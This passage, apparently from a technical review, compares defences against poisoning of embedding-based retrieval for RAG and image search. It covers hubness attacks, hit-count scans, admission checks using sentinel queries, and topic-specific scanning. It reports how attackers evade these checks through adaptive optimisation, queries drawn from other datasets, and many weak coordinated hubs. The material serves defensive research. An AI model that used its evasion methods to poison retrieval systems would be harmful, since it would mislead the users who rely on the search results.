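|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | not given | 54.9 | not given | 52.9 | not given |
| ZN | 83.1 | 85.8 | 65.4 | 89.7 | 68.7 | 87.5 |
| CL2 | 1.7 | 58.7 | 12.3 | 76.7 | 10.0 | 66.8 |
| noHub | 0.7 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 11.4 | 47.3 | 10.4 |
| Hit count | 7.1 | 96.3 | 1.5 | 94.6 | 1.6 | 94.5 |

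The hit count is by far the best of these. It uses a small sample of stored vectors as queries, counts how often each stored vector appears in the results, and removes any vector whose count is more than twice the median non-zero count. The sample queries take seconds with an approximate search index.

The hit count failed when the attacker used different material to find the centres. In this second version of the attack, Li and colleagues collected questions from other public datasets, embedded them with the same model and placed malicious vectors at the centres of the resulting clusters, without seeing the target database. On HotpotQA, malicious vectors held 93.4% of the top-ten places without a defence and 91.9% with the hit count. The defence lowered their share from 81.5% to 68.1% on NQ and from 39.0% to 17.4% on MSMARCO. Questions lie in a different part of the space from the documents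 that answer them, so searches using a sample of stored documents rarely retrieve a vector placed among the questions, while real users' searches often do. SeCon-RAG, a filter that rejects vectors too close to the centres of document clusters, has the same weakness. It caught 98.3% of the malicious vectors in the first version of the attack but only 13.5% in the second.

This problem could be worse in a shared embedding space, where images and texts lie further apart than questions and documents usually do. In ImageBind, the average cosine similarity is 0.292 between two random images but only 0.014 between a random image and a random text. A hub for text search has to move towards the texts, so a scan that uses stored images as queries may largely miss it. Cisco's scanner drew half its test queries from stored items and half from the centres of item clusters, although it can include real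 queries if the operator has them. Habler and colleagues don't make clear whether their MS COCO hubs targeted captions or images, so their 90% doesn't show whether such a scan would catch hubs aimed at text queries. Scanning with text queries would be safer for a text-to-image search engine.

### Checking an item before storing it

A periodic scan leaves a new hub in the results until the next scan. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, published in June, apply a similar count to each document before the engine stores it. They keep M sentinel queries, a fixed sample of realistic searches. For each sentinel q_j, the system records τ_j, the similarity of the tenth-best document already in the collection. A new document d would enter the top ten for that sentinel if its similarity exceeds τ_j, so its hub score is

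$$h(d)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf 1\big[d\cdot q_j>\tau_j\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The system quarantines documents whose score passes a threshold θ. Pathak and Sharma set θ at 0.0007, which flagged 1% of a separate sample of ordinary documents. With 5,571 sentinels, a document can therefore enter the top ten for only about four of them before the system holds it back.

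Computing the score takes 0.18 milliseconds. Updating the thresholds τ_j after a document enters the collection takes another 0.72 milliseconds, and together these steps make up about 3.1% of the 29.3 milliseconds needed to embed and store a document. The share would be larger for an image engine with a fast encoder, but the delay would still be negligible compared with purification.

The tests used 100,000 text documents, mostly on finance and medicine. The check wrongly held back 1.1% of definitions and overviews, 1.2% of random documents and none of 1,500 Wikipedia passages from other fields, so general documents are not especially likely to be flagged. But it flagged 86% of natural hubs, which Pathak and Sharma define as the top 1% of documents, because they look just like attacks by this measure. At a rate of 1.2%, the check would quarantine 12,000 of a million ordinary documents, six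 times Cisco's smaller alert budget. Roughly 8,600 of those would be natural hubs. Pathak and Sharma propose judging natural hubs by their source, but haven't built that step.

They also tested an attacker who knows about the check. The attacker doesn't have the sentinel queries but has similar ones, and optimises a vector to reach many queries on one topic while avoiding queries on other topics. A weight λ sets how strongly the attack avoids them. The check caught all universal hubs, and the table gives the results for topic hubs.

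| λ | All queries reached | Target topic reached | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.1% | 93% | 100% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 59% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 25% | 92.5% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 7% | 35.5% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 0% | 0% |

A hub could escape only by giving up most of its influence. The check has had a better adaptive test than most of the defences above, but with e5-large, one of the five encoders tested, it caught only 58% of topic hubs. It also caught fewer hubs made from real text. Pathak and Sharma used HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to change a text piece by piece, to write documents whose embeddings approximated the ideal hub. The check caught 91% of these on average over five runs, and 79% in the worst run. No one has run the check on images, but these documents had an average cosine of 0.86 with the ideal vector, the same as the image hubs above, so the 91% may be a better guide to images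 than the 100%.

### Does scanning by subject help?

Habler and colleagues at Cisco disagree with Pathak and Sharma about whether topic-specific scanning helps catch hubs aimed at one subject. Habler and colleagues planted ten such hubs together with 15 harmless universal hubs and allowed their scanner ten alerts. The harmless hubs took all ten places, so recall was 0%. In domain mode, which uses only queries from the target domain, recall was 100%. Pathak and Sharma found that calculating a separate score for each topic gave their own check no reliable benefit across five encoders and two collections. They also ran Cisco's scanner on their own data, where it caught every hub with or without domain mode.

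Their explanation is that the embeddings of all queries share a common direction. The average query on each topic points partly the same way, with a cosine of 0.47 to 0.96 depending on the encoder. A vector that moves towards one topic therefore also moves towards the others, and can't easily dominate one topic without showing up in others.

The MS COCO results of Zhang and colleagues offer an outside test, with hubs that are real images. They support Pathak and Sharma for one kind of concept-specific hub and Cisco for the other. A hub aimed at a cluster of captions ranks first for 8.6% of all captions, or about 2,150. The average cluster has 25 captions, so the hub also captures dozens of unrelated captions for each intended one. Its total is 21 times that of the strongest natural hub, which ranks first for 102 captions, so any overall count would find it. A hub aimed at a single word ranks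 first for about 0.2% of all captions, or about 50, which is half the strongest natural hub's total. An overall count would place this hub below at least one harmless image and perhaps many. Among captions that contain the chosen word, however, it ranks first for 28.6% and reaches the top ten for 61.7%, so a scan limited to those captions should expose it.

The three studies also tested rather different things:

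| | Habler and colleagues | Pathak and Sharma | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | About 5,000 items in the main tests | 100,000 texts | 5,000 images |
| Form of the hub | Vector | Vector, or text written to match one | Image altered within 16/255 |
| Target | One domain | One of 500 topics | One word, or one of 1,000 clusters |
| Top-ten share of all queries | Not given | 6.6% at λ = 2 | Word 0.7%, cluster 18.4% |
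| Competing hubs | 15 planted, harmless | Natural only | Natural only |
| Overall count | Found none with ten alerts | Found all at λ = 2 | Not tested |
| Count by subject | Found all | Found all at λ = 2 | Not tested |

The size of the collection explains part of the disagreement. With 5,000 images, the average image appears in the top ten for 10/5,000, or 0.2%, of captions, so the word-specific hub's 0.7% is only 3.5 times the average. With 100,000 documents, the average is 0.01%, and Pathak and Sharma's threshold is seven times that. A hub that still reached 0.7% of queries there would be at 70 times the average and easy to catch. It would probably reach fewer queries because it would face more competition, but hubs should generally stand out more as a collection grows.

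Cisco's test also made the overall scan look worse than it was. The scan had a 99.5% probability of scoring a targeted hub above a randomly chosen harmless item. In a gallery of 5,000, this puts about 25 harmless items above each targeted hub on average, and 15 of those could be the harmless universal hubs planted for the test. Allowing a few dozen alerts might have caught most of the targeted hubs without any domain mode. Real collections may not contain 15 harmless universal hubs, since even the strongest natural hub in MS COCO ranked first for only 0.4% of captions.

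Habler and colleagues also limited the successful scan to the domain under attack, which a defender usually doesn't know. Without that knowledge, the defender has to scan every domain, and the researchers' version of MS COCO has 40. If 0.2% of a million items were flagged in each, the defender could face 40 × 2,000 = 80,000 alerts, less any overlap. If the scanner forms its domains by clustering embeddings, captions that share a word may also be scattered over several domains, which would again hide a hub specific to that word.

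Pathak and Sharma found one case in which an effective hub could escape the overall check, a narrow collection of COVID-19 research for which they had only 50 queries. Scoring by topic did even worse there, because ordinary documents in such a narrow field also match many of its queries. Their claim that scoring by topic has zero benefit is also a little too strong. Over five runs of the vector attack, it caught an average of 1.8 percentage points more than the overall check at its best setting, with a gain of 6.5 points in one run. Against the written documents, it caught 6 points fewer. A sensible defender would start with an overall check and add separate scans for the few subjects where manipulation would do the most harm, such as medical advice.

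### Many weak hubs instead of one strong one

All these counts look for an item that does too much by itself. At λ = 8, a topic hub reached only 7% of its target queries, and Pathak and Sharma regard it as a failed attack. But about 65% of such hubs passed the check. If an attacker submits 20 of them, 13 get through on average. If each reaches an independent 7% of the topic, at least one appears for

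$$1-0.93^{13}\approx61\%$$

of the queries, slightly more than the 59% that a single hub reached at λ = 2 and was caught for. This is optimistic for the attacker, since the hubs that pass are probably the weaker ones and may overlap. An attacker could reduce the overlap by aiming each at a different part of the topic. Pathak and Sharma propose a monitor that watches for many inconspicuous documents arriving in the same region, but they leave attacks with several documents out of their tests.

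Others have since shown that such coordination works for text. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, October 2026) describes an attack that uses two kinds of document. "Satellites" each cover a different part of a topic, and "hubs" link them, so a search that finds one document tends to find the others. The attacker needs no access to the search engine's encoder, only the ability to place ordinary text where the engine will collect it. In a collection of two million Wikipedia documents, the attack's retrieval success rate stayed above 72% on questions the attacker had not seen in advance, and Chen and colleagues report that existing defences could not effectively stop it. They also cite a study by Pathak in which coordinated documents evade checks at admission.

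Filtering the results of each search has not solved the problem either. TrustRAG splits the top ten results into two groups and flags the denser one. In tests by Li and colleagues, it flagged 73.7% of malicious vectors in the first version of the black-hole attack and 58.3% in the second, but the top ten contained so few clean documents that only one to three remained. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests similar filters on a CLIP-based search of chest X-rays and reports. One removes results that differ too much from the rest, and another removes those with suspiciously high similarity. The attack still had a high success rate against both, because its images and texts were optimised to look like ordinary medical records.
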